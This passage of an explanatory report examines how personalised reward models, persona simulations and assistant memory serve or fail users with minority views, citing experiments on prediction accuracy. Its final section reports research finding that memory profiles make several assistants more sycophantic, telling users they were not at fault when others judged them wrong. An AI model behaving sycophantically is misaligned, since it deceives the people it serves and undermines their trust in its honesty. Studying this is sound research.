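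In the second dataset, Personal-LLM, ten existing reward models scored eight responses to every prompt. Each of the 100 simulated users is a weighted mixture of these ten models, but the researchers drew the weights so unevenly that nearly every user follows just one model. They calculated how often the other 99 users would agree with each user's choices, and defined the minority as the 15 users with the least agreement.

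The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two responses a user would prefer. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Reward model | DSP minority | DSP majority | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, not personalised | 31% | 79% | 57% | 88% |
| VPL | 31% | 77% | 50% | 87% |
| GPO | 34% | 78% | 34% | 89% |
| P-RLHF | 70% | 78% | 70% | 89% |
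| P-RLHF with extra weight on minorities | 73% | 76% | 73% | 90% |
| PAFO | 74% | 79% | 75% | 91% |

On DSP, VPL was right about minority users 31 per cent of the time and GPO 34 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A model that ignored the user and ranked the five kinds of answer by popularity would average 25 per cent for the same users. Both methods infer a user's preferences from her earlier choices, but they seem to have made little use of those choices, since their accuracy is not far above that of the popularity ranking. The problem is hard to see in the pooled model's overall accuracy of 72 per cent, because the minority makes up only 15 per cent of users.

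On Personal-LLM, both methods served the minority worse than the pooled model did. P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user, did far better on both datasets. So personalisation can close most of the gap, but taking account of who the user is isn't enough on its own.

### Why common preferences dominate training

Zhao and colleagues trace the gap to the way reward models learn. Suppose 85 per cent of recorded choices favour response A and 15 per cent favour B, and let p be the model's current probability that a user prefers A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each choice of A pushes the score gap up in proportion to 1 − p, and each choice of B pushes it down in proportion to p. The net push is

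0.85(1 − p) − 0.15p = 0.85 − p

Training starts near p = 0.5, so the score gap moves towards A until p reaches 0.85. At that point, each choice of B shifts the gap nearly six times as much as each choice of A, but there are nearly six times as many choices of A, so the two effects cancel out.

A personalised model can avoid this by using a high p for some users and a low p for others. But it has to learn from the same data that users differ, and only 15 per cent of the choices show this. Predicting A for everybody reduces the error fastest at first. Zhao and colleagues trained for only one or two passes through 20 comparisons per user, so some of the methods may never have learned to do more than that.

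Conflicting judgements can also interfere with each other inside a shared model. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) gave each annotator a separate output on top of one language model. In one dataset, a liberal woman, a moderate woman and a conservative man had rated Arabic tweets for misogyny. The method predicted the majority label much less well than an ordinary model did, scoring 0.58 against 0.78, even though it should have suited three people with such distinct outlooks. Vitsakis and colleagues suspect that 657 training tweets were too few and that the three people's labels changed the shared language model in conflicting ways. They still prefer modelling individuals because it lets decision-makers amplify minority views, a benefit they argue the usual scores don't capture.

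### Training specialists and merging them

PAFO, short for Pareto Fairness Optimization, is meant to help minorities without making anyone else worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Zhao and colleagues first train a P-RLHF reward model on everybody's comparisons. Because the majority dominates this data, the model serves as the majority's specialist. They then copy it and train each copy further on one minority group's comparisons to produce that group's specialist.

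A developer usually doesn't know which group a user belongs to, so keeping all the specialists would be impractical. The last step therefore combines them in a single model, the student, which starts as a copy of a minority specialist and trains on everyone's data. For each comparison, the student learns partly from the user's choice and partly from the probability that her group's specialist gives to that choice. Learning from another model's probabilities is called distillation. The finished student needs a user's history and identity as input, but not her group.

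On DSP, the minority specialist predicted minority choices correctly 83 per cent of the time, more often than any model in the table predicted the majority's. So these preferences were no harder to learn than common ones. But the specialist's accuracy for the majority fell to 49 per cent. PAFO reached 74 per cent for the minority while keeping the majority at 79 per cent. Its improvement over P-RLHF for the minority was a little over a third of the specialist's.

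A much simpler method, counting each minority comparison as 1.1 to 1.3 comparisons during training, did almost as well as PAFO. It raised minority accuracy to 73 per cent on both datasets, although it lowered majority accuracy by two points on DSP. The Personal-LLM minority has 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so PAFO's lead over simple weighting there is five correct predictions out of 300. The evidence that minorities benefit from training that specifically accounts for them is much stronger than the evidence that they need PAFO.

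Both remedies also require the developer to know during training who is in the minority. Zhao and colleagues knew this because they had created the users. In Personal-LLM, they could calculate what the 99 other users would have chosen in every comparison. Real annotators have usually judged different responses from one another, so a developer working with them would have to estimate who is unusual from a few shared items, and would make mistakes. The researchers also list as a limitation that they did not have people check how the unfairness, or its reduction, shows up in practice.

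### A user whom nobody resembles

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods and reported accuracy for each user. They used a version of Personal-LLM with eight simulated users, each an existing reward model. A majority vote of the eight users agreed with user 8 only 33 per cent of the time.

| Reward model | User 8 | Average of the other seven |
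|---|---|---|
| Pooled, not personalised | 35% | 77% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% |
| A separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

VPL's results were identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, so it again seems to have learned nothing about individuals. P-RLHF, which learns partly from other users, did better than separate models for six of the eight, but it reduced accuracy for user 8 from 71 to 57 per cent. Learning from other users helps when some of them are similar, and none were similar to user 8.

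Dong and colleagues found that GPO served user 8 best but did worse than chance for two of the other users. Zhao and colleagues, in contrast, found that it served the Personal-LLM minority worst of all. Dong and colleagues had at least 125 comparisons per user, while Zhao and colleagues had 20, and the two teams used different language models and different users. Whichever difference explains the conflicting results, a developer can't rely on a method's reputation for serving minorities and has to measure accuracy for each person on its own data.

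GPO also did best with new users. After 30 comparisons from each, its average accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 74 for the pooled model and 85 for separate models trained on the full data. Assigning each new user the model of the most similar existing user hardly improved on pooling. These figures are also averages, which could easily hide a new user like user 8.

Only one of the three datasets in the study came from real people. It contains judgements of summaries by the five annotators who contributed the most, and the majority vote matched each annotator's judgements 81 to 87 per cent of the time. The best personalised method reached 68 per cent accuracy, and the pooled model reached 64. Because the five mostly agreed, the result can't show how well personalisation works for a real person with rare views.

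### The cost to safety and reasoning

Tuning a reward model to one person's preferences can damage what it had already learned. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that picked the safer response in 92 per cent of cases on a standard test and the better-reasoned one in 84 per cent. After they tuned it to individual users in P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose users have directly opposed tastes, those figures fell to 82 and 77 per cent. Tuning on Personal-LLM lowered the safety score to 88 per cent and hardly changed the reasoning score. Tuning on data from the five real annotators had no noticeable effect on either score.

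Dong and colleagues call this loss a "personalization tax", but the name seems misleading. In their results, a single pooled model trained on the same P-SOUPS data did even worse, scoring 70 per cent for safety and 58 for reasoning. The loss therefore seems to come from further training on these preferences, and training on contradictory ones all at once makes it worse. If so, developers can avoid it only by choosing different data or protecting the model's earlier abilities in some other way, not by refusing to personalise.

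*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to a user's profile or history at the time of use left out useful options, and that which options they left out depended on the user's characteristics.

### Whether better training is enough

Someone who builds these systems could reply that these are engineering faults, that better methods already ignore minorities less than early ones did, and that there is no reason to think progress will stop. The DSP results strongly support this. Minority accuracy rose from 31 to 74 per cent without any new data, and the specialists' results show that the same 20 comparisons per user contain enough information to reach 83 per cent.

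*P-GenRM* (2026) adds some support from real people. It sorted users of the PRISM dataset into groups with similar preferences, and each group supplied between 18 and 930 comparisons. Its reward model was right on 65.3 per cent of comparisons overall, and 65.2 per cent when every group counted equally. The second figure would have been clearly lower if the model had been much less accurate for small groups than for large ones. But an average can still hide low accuracy for some small groups, and a person who resembles nobody else is grouped with people she disagrees with.

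Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether the user belongs to a small group or is unlike anyone else in the data. In the earlier example about getting to the station, 20 per cent of residents usually preferred the longer answer about lifts, and a new user who chose it twice was 95 per cent likely to be one of them. If only 2 per cent of residents were like that, the likelihood would be 62 per cent after two choices and 94 per cent after three. A user from a small group therefore needs to make only about one extra comparison, provided the model has already learned from others that the group exists. If nobody like her is in the data, the developer can learn her view only from her own judgements. Better training can largely solve the problem for small groups, but for people like user 8 the developer also needs more data from the person herself.

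Real people are also less predictable than simulated ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of the original PRISM participants talk to four models without knowing which was which, then rate and rank them. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69 per cent of the time. No training method can therefore remove all of the remaining error, and some of this error may affect people with unusual views more, if none of the responses contains what they want.

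Current systems don't predict individual preferences especially well even for ordinary users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 per cent in every subject area. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised responses, although trained annotators also agreed only moderately with one another. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well do better, but greater capability doesn't by itself give a model information about an unusual person's views.

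The research lacks a test on real people that reports accuracy by how rare their views are. *PRISM-X* comes closest, since its participants judged models that had learned from their own earlier ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the model with P-RLHF-style personalisation 1.5 points higher than one tuned on everyone's pooled preferences. An average gain this small could still mean a gain of 29 points for one person in twenty and nothing for anybody else.

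### What accurate prediction can establish

Half of the test of whether a system has captured a person's view is to compare its predictions with her own judgements on new cases. The best methods now do fairly well on this half for small groups of simulated users. For real people with rare views, the most direct evidence is still Lowmanstone and colleagues' finding that errors grow with disagreement.

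The test also requires that the person recognise the reasons the system attributes to her, and none of these experiments measured this. A model can predict choices correctly for the wrong reasons. In *PRISM-X*, every additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that people would choose it by about 1.6. Suppose a wheelchair user keeps choosing longer answers about a station because they explain where the lifts are. A reward model that has learned only that she likes long answers will predict all these choices, but it will also favour a long answer about the station's architecture that doesn't mention the lifts.

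Even if a model predicts her choices accurately, her view may not affect an AI system's answers. Zhao and colleagues measured how well reward models predict choices, but did not use those models to tune a language model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* shows how a developer can model a view and then lose it through averaging. Its most elaborate model had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, but averaged them all to give an answer. On disputed posts, that answer matched a label from the minority side 31 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a model trained only on majority labels.

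More accurate predictions provide neither authorisation from the people being predicted nor the power for them to contest the results. If Lowmanstone and colleagues are right that withholding ratings reduces accuracy only slightly, a developer can still predict the judgements of someone with common views when she keeps most of them to herself. Predictions are wrong more often for someone with rare views, but like the annotators on the simulated juries, she can't correct them unless the developer shows them to her.

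## Group labels and simulated people as substitutes

To model a person's views, developers need that person's judgements, but they often have none from the people whose views are hardest to guess. Some developers instead predict a person's view from traits such as age, gender or disability. Others ask a language model to answer as a member of the person's group. Both methods are cheap, but they replace what the person would say with a guess based on similar people.

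### Group averages and individual views

Suppose 60 per cent of wheelchair users and 40 per cent of other residents call a post about disabled parking harmful. Despite this big gap, a developer who assumes that every wheelchair user finds the post harmful will be wrong about 40 per cent of them. Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

The trait still has some value. Without it, the developer would guess "harmless" for everybody and be right about only 40 per cent of wheelchair users. Knowing who uses a wheelchair raises that to 60 per cent. But if wheelchair users are 2 per cent of residents, accuracy across the city rises only from 59.6 to 60 per cent, so a study that reports only overall accuracy could easily miss the benefit.

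Most of this value disappears once the developer has a few of the person's own judgements. Suppose strict people flag nine such posts in ten and lenient people flag one in ten. The percentages above would then mean that 62.5 per cent of wheelchair users are strict, as are 37.5 per cent of everyone else. Someone who has flagged two posts out of two is almost certainly strict, whichever group she belongs to. The chance that she flags a third is 89 per cent if she uses a wheelchair and 88 per cent if she doesn't.

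### Traits, values and past answers

An early test with real annotators found much the same. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 Americans from the dataset behind the jury study. Their basic model had a separate output for each annotator. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, testing one trait at a time. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of similar sizes.

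The real groups gave no significant improvement over random groups or no groups. For women's labels, the scores were 62.25 with real groups, 62.41 with random groups and 62.23 with none, on a scale from 0 to 100. But the model already had about 22 labels from each person, so the experiment shows only that traits add little when a model has someone's own judgements. The texts were also toxic in a general sense, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect traits to matter more when texts are about the groups in question. Only 23 annotators were non-binary, too few to detect a moderate benefit for them.

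Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also tested predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings. When the training data included other ratings by the same person, adding that person's age, gender, race and education improved predictions slightly. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them far more, and including the traits alongside the ID brought no further gain. For people who were not in the training data, the traits made almost no difference.

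The small gain was misleading because it came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data. There was hardly any gain for annotators who shared a common combination. The model was using a description such as "Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree" to identify one annotator whose habits it had learned, and it had learned almost nothing about Hispanic women in general. Such a description can also reveal who the annotator is, which is the privacy risk described earlier.

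Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite in their study of targeted groups. They predicted ratings better from raters' backgrounds and survey answers than from raters' ID numbers. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. It may be partly because Fleisig and colleagues' survey included a question about whether toxic posts are a problem, and the answer to that is closer to an opinion than to a trait.

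*P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) appears to support using demographic traits to predict how people label text. In this dataset, 543 people in Britain and the United States made 28,775 annotations of Instagram, YouTube and Reddit comments, marking which of ten social dimensions, such as support, conflict or fun, each comment contained. Gender, age and education were all statistically significant predictors of the labels. Men marked an average of 1.83 dimensions per comment and women 1.70, and they also favoured different dimensions.

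These effects are real but small. The difference between men's and women's choices of dimension is less than 0.1 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The platform a comment came from mattered more than any trait of the annotator. With so many annotations, a study can detect a difference between two averages that is too slight to help much in predicting one person's answer. Cercas Curry and colleagues did not test predictions for people outside their data. They also conclude that members of a group agree with each other more than people in general do, but the evidence is uneven. Corrected for chance, agreement about "support" in YouTube comments was 0.26 among everyone, 0.26 among women and 0.24 among men.

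People's past statements predict their other opinions better than their traits do, provided the statements are about something similar. In *PRIMEX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) asked 858 Americans 30 opinion questions from Pew surveys on three subjects. The participants also explained nine of their answers in writing and completed a short worldview questionnaire, which covered, for example, whether they see the world as safe. From demographic traits alone, GPT-4o predicted 42.4 per cent of the remaining answers correctly. Nine past answers raised this to 45.2 per cent, and the explanations and worldview together raised it to 48.3 per cent.

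Most of the last gain came from the explanations. But the same additions raised accuracy only from 39.2 to 40.7 per cent when the past answers were about food and medicine and the test questions were about the economy and the country's future. A developer will therefore learn little about a wheelchair user's views on pavements from her views on organic food.

### Asking a model to play a member of a group

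In persona prompting, a researcher describes a person and asks a model to answer as that person. The prompt in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists traits such as age, religion and household income, and tells the model, "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". It can also include the person's answers to earlier questions. If the prompt contains only a group label, everything else about the person has to come from the model's training.

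*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared language models' answers with those of 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities in the United States, among them Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of a different group would. Four models from 2023 gave 100 answers for each identity and question.

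One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. The researchers used six measures of similarity and four models, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", although such people's views on immigration presumably have little to do with their eyesight.

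Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because text online rarely states who wrote it, so the words "person with impaired vision" often appear where somebody else is describing such people. In support, they found that replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants. But no name indicates poor eyesight, so this remedy is unavailable for many groups. The researchers found no misportrayal in toxicity ratings, where the personas barely changed the models' answers.

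The models' answers for each group also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, the two GPT models tended to use only three of the five possible positions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a training objective that rewards the most likely text, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a model that met the objective perfectly would reproduce the full spread of what people write. Post-training, which they also mention, is a more likely cause. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve the problem, because the output became incoherent before it was as varied as people's answers.

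Lin (2024) argues in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that telling a model to be a "Black woman" treats the identity as if it came with a fixed set of opinions. Lin recommends adding circumstances, such as a job, a city and some interests, but warns that the researcher then decides which parts of the identity matter. A wheelchair user, for instance, might not mention her wheelchair when asked about immigration.

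### Simulations built from interviews

The strongest results in favour of simulation come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since redone their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, personality tests, economic games and five experiments, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, without being shown those answers.

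| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

It is fairer to judge the simulations by how much they improve on 59.3 per cent, the accuracy anyone could get by ignoring differences between individuals. People's own consistency was 20 points higher. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of that gap, while demographic traits closed about a twentieth. The best result is usually presented as 92 per cent of the person's own accuracy, but that figure includes the accuracy available without knowing anything about the individual. Opus 5.5 is far more capable than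 the models in Wang's study, but its greater capability did little to make demographic traits informative.

With traits alone, the model's answers matched those it gave with no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey, its answers matched the no-information answers 64 per cent of the time and the person's own 73 per cent, so the simulation resembled the individual more than a generic respondent. The simulated answers also became more varied, with their standard deviation rising from 70 per cent of that of the real answers to 87 per cent.

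Some stereotyping remained even then. Real participants' attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology. For simulated participants, the correlation was 0.57 when the simulations were based on traits and 0.38 when they were based on interviews and surveys, so simulated conservatives held conservative opinions more consistently than real ones. The interviews and surveys also did not improve predictions of participants' behaviour, including their generosity, in economic games where they could win real money.

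The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered when they took the survey twice. The accuracy gap between people who attend religious services more and less often rose from 2.7 points to 3.9. The sample was English-speaking and underrepresented people who had not finished high school, and a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have had about 21 members. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they had designed the study and collected the data before then.

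These results are good evidence that a model can use what a person has said to predict her answers to other questions. But every accurate simulation in the study was based on a two-hour interview with a real person. If anything, the results support interviewing people, and they don't help a developer who has no wheelchair users to interview.

### Matching totals without matching people

A researcher who needs only the overall distribution of opinion can do without individual data. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) generates a varied pool of simulated people, then uses regression to choose a small number of them and weight their answers to match a real survey's published results on some questions. It then uses the same weights to predict the results on the other questions. Across 14 Pew surveys, the method cost about 80 cents a survey and had a mean squared error of 0.014, or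 a typical error of about 12 percentage points in the share choosing an answer.

The simulated people in this method don't represent anyone. On an international survey, a varied pool of them could matter more than one generated for the right country, except on questions where cultures differ sharply. The method also does almost nothing to protect small groups from being misrepresented. If everyone in a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population changed their mind, the total would move by at most two percentage points, well within the error. To reproduce the group's opinions, the researcher would need to survey the group.

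### Obstacles and objections

Agnew and colleagues list four practical obstacles to replacing participants with models. Models make things up. Their answers go out of date, a problem known as value lock-in. They reproduce the opinions of liberal, educated and well-paid people more readily than those of older, religious or widowed people. Text is also a poor substitute for reaction times, facial expressions and other non-verbal evidence. Recent interviews reduce the first three obstacles for the people interviewed, and Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome all four.

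Agnew and colleagues have another objection, which accuracy alone would not answer. When a participant clicks "2" on a seven-point scale, the researcher takes it as a preference because she can imagine being in the participant's place. In their example, an alien wanders into the laboratory and nudges the mouse. The computer records a 2, but the researcher has no basis for adding it to her results. This objection is persuasive if she treats a model's answer as an opinion in its own right, but less so if she treats it as a forecast of what a particular person would say, because she can check the forecast with that person.

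Lin points out, though, that researchers can't assume a simulation matches a group, so they need data from real people to confirm it, and collecting those data uses up much of the saving. A simulation that matched the group on last year's questions also may not match it on this year's.

Pew Research Center (2026) does not use AI to create or model public opinion. It says AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republicans less well than Democrats. Park and colleagues found the first two problems in Opus 5.5 but almost no partisan lean, so the third problem may be shrinking. Pew adds that the point of polling is to ask real people, even if AI comes to imitate them more accurately.

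Simulated people can also get into a survey without the researcher's knowledge. Pew Research Center estimates that a fraudster with five bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month from online surveys that anyone can join. Small groups are especially vulnerable. If a sample has 30 real wheelchair users and 15 bots that claim to use wheelchairs, the bots are about one per cent of the sample but a third of its apparent wheelchair users.

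### Which uses survive

The case for simulation rests partly on price, which one proposal that Agnew and colleagues reviewed put at a thirtieth of what crowdworkers charge. Simulation based on a single interview could also spare members of small groups some of the repeated questioning they face because there are so few of them. The interview may not have to be long, since the accuracy of Park and colleagues' simulations fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when they deleted four fifths of each transcript. Simulation can also spare people from reading abuse to label it. Wang and colleagues document how models misportray identity groups, but they still accept simulation for pilot studies, for work that would otherwise cost too much, and for studies that could distress participants.

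Simulated people are easiest to defend in pilot studies, because real participants follow and can correct the mistakes. A simulated panel might reveal that a question about dropped kerbs is ambiguous, or help a researcher choose between several designs. In the five experiments Park and colleagues ran, simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92, though five is a small number. But the best simulation exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on that estimate would recruit about 1/24 of the participants needed.

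Simulation is also reasonable for generating ideas, such as ways a transport assistant might fail. The personas don't need identity labels for this. Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from personas with random details, such as a favourite meal or a cat called George, as from personas labelled by race, gender or disability.

Using simulated people as evidence of what a group thinks is much harder to justify when nobody has asked the group. Suppose 80 per cent of wheelchair users want more car-free streets, but a model simulating them gives that answer only 65 per cent of the time. Ten thousand simulated answers would give an estimate of 65 per cent, with a margin of error of about one point. A random sample of thirty real wheelchair users would give a much rougher estimate, but one centred on 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues consider substitution most harmful for questions about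 what it is like to belong to a group, where the answer depends on members' own experience.

Park and colleagues' results best support using simulations to predict a person's answers to questions closely related to ones they have already answered. A wheelchair users' organisation could interview its members once, let a developer test new versions of an assistant on simulations of them, and ask members to correct a sample of the simulated answers. The members would have to agree specifically to this use. Park and colleagues' participants consented only to academic research, so no company may use their interviews to test a product.

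## What personalisation gives a minority user, and what it leaves unchanged

A person who uses an assistant can tell it what she wants, so the developer doesn't need to simulate her. If a wheelchair user writes that she needs step-free routes, later answers can include them, whatever the annotators preferred. This is probably the quickest remedy for many people with uncommon needs or values. But it changes only the answers that one person receives, and an AI system also affects minorities through its answers to everyone else.

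### How assistants adapt to a user

According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), many assistants put a profile of the user, or some of her earlier conversations, before her current question. The model processes this text along with the question, but the model itself, which all users share, doesn't change.

Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on the user's written instructions, saved memories, past chats, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users write the instructions themselves, but they play a smaller and smaller part in deciding what goes into memory. When OpenAI introduced the feature in April 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved a detail only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember it. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process began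 compiling memories from people's chat history a year later, and the company started rolling out a much more capable version in June 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but the summary is incomplete, and the list of sources that may appear below an answer doesn't necessarily show everything that shaped the answer.

ChatGPT also lets users choose a default, professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient or cynical personality. OpenAI says that these change the style and tone of answers but not the assistant's abilities or safety rules. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* describes separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A wheelchair user can use these settings to change the tone of directions to the station, but she will need an instruction or a memory to make sure that the directions mention the lifts.

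Other assistants have similar features. Claude can search a user's past chats when she asks and carry what it remembers into new ones, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic says memory is on by default for individual plans. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reported in August 2026 that memory leaves out health, politics and gender identity unless the user opts in. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that Meta's assistant can use her activity on Facebook and Instagram.

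Users control only part of personalisation. On Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owner decides whether Claude's memory is available. Workplace administrators have similar powers over ChatGPT, and parents can manage the memory settings of a teenager's linked account. The companies choose the defaults, the topics that memory skips and the safety rules that no setting can change.

### What a minority user gains

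In the earlier 80/20 example about directions to the station, the smaller group would have to persuade more than three in eight members of the larger group before the answer about lifts could win a vote. A user who writes an instruction doesn't have to persuade anyone, and if the model follows it, she is equally well off however many people share her preference.

Methods that predict a person's preferences from other people's choices tend to be less accurate for people with unusual views. A written instruction has an advantage for these users because it requires no such prediction. Memory falls somewhere in between, because the system has to work out from past conversations which details matter and when.

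OpenAI illustrates the benefit with a traveller planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggested the skyline, crowded food halls and shopping districts. With memory, it suggested a bird park, a night safari and restaurants that take reservations, because this traveller photographs wildlife and dislikes cramped seating. OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature, so it shows how memory is supposed to work, not how often it does. The same mechanism could give a grieving religious user a reply that draws on her faith, even if annotators compared only secular replies. But an instruction can only bring out what the model can already write. If the model has learned little about her religion, the reply will be generic or wrong.

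Personalisation is substantive representation in Pitkin's terms, because the assistant acts on the user's behalf. She also has some power to contest how the system uses her views, by correcting a memory, deleting it or switching the feature off.

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue that personalisation can give individuals more autonomy and make AI systems more inclusive of people whom a single standard serves badly. The risks they list include the effort it demands of users, loss of privacy, the reinforcement of people's existing biases, and polarisation.

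### The default stays as it was

A model that knows nothing about the user gives answer y to prompt x with probability P(y | x), its default. A personalised assistant answers according to P(y | x, h), where h is the text it holds about the user. What a wheelchair user adds to her own h does not change the default. If a shopkeeper asks whether a ramp is worth the money, the answer he gets depends on the default and his own h, not on hers.

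Answers like this matter because conversations with assistants change people's opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models. Three quarters were assigned to discuss the proposals, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The models had no profiles of the participants, so the experiment measured the influence of their default behaviour.

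That influence may well be benign. The average shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in earlier deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts who disagree. They also differed little between the six models. But a minority user's own settings can't change the default answers that other people get about her needs.

One answer to this objection is that other people can personalise their assistants too, and the default will matter less as more of them do. With memory switched on automatically, they don't have to do anything. But the memories stored for the shopkeeper are about his deliveries and rent, so his personalised answers may give ramps less attention than the default would. A better answer is that companies can offer personalisation and also improve the default. Personalisation may still weaken their incentive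 to do so, because users who have fixed their own answers have less reason to complain, and a "thumbs up" on a personalised answer tells the company little about what was wrong with the default.

### People who are affected but don't use the system

A private writing assistant can give each user a different draft, but a moderation system has to make one decision about each post for everybody. If a forum member posts a joke about wheelchair users and ramps, personalising the software for him or for the moderators doesn't help wheelchair users, many of whom may not have an account.

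The forum could leave the joke up but hide it from members who would probably find it harmful. That would spare a wheelchair user from reading it. But everyone else would still see it, including people who might treat her differently as a result. The forum would also still need a common rule for posts that nobody should see.

When a system must give everyone the same output, Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for one that satisfies several concerns at once, such as a response that is both concise and free of discrimination. This is promising for generated text, but less so for a decision with only two possible outcomes.

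A writing assistant can affect people other than its user once the user shares a draft. For example, a landlord might use one to write a letter refusing a tenant's request for a ramp. The assistant can adapt to the landlord's tone and aims, but the instructions in the tenant's own account don't affect his letter. Whether the letter mentions her legal rights depends on the model's default behaviour and the company's rules.

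### Having to disclose a difference

People the default suits get good answers without saying anything about themselves. A wheelchair user has to mention her needs, and before assistants had memory, she had to do so in every new conversation. Memory removes much of this repetition. OpenAI says users no longer have to introduce themselves from scratch.

Telling an assistant something personal is a bigger commitment when the assistant remembers it. By default, Claude leaves health, politics and gender identity out of its memory, which protects people from having a record they never asked for. But minority users often need a different answer on these subjects, so they have to opt in or keep repeating themselves. Sometimes a user can avoid the problem by stating a need without the reason for it. For example, "Always include step-free routes" reveals less than "I use a wheelchair". This is harder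 when a user's medical treatment affects which advice is safe.

Withdrawing a disclosure takes several steps. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a detail but leaves its source in place. To remove the detail completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which she first mentioned it, and any copies in files or connected apps. Depending on her settings, OpenAI may also train its models on what ChatGPT remembers, which raises the problems of consent discussed earlier.

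An assistant can also infer what a user never says. Jain and colleagues asked two models to describe people's politics from two weeks of their ordinary chats. Participants considered GPT-4.1 Mini's description reasonably accurate in 71 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 per cent. Inference saves people the effort of explaining their views but takes away their choice about whether to reveal them.

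### Whether profiles make assistants too agreeable

An assistant that adapts to a user may tell her what she wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Jain and colleagues tested for it with 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks and sent 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, whose members had judged each poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

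Each model answered with no information about the user, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The last two columns show the percentage-point change from the first.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With full chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
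| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

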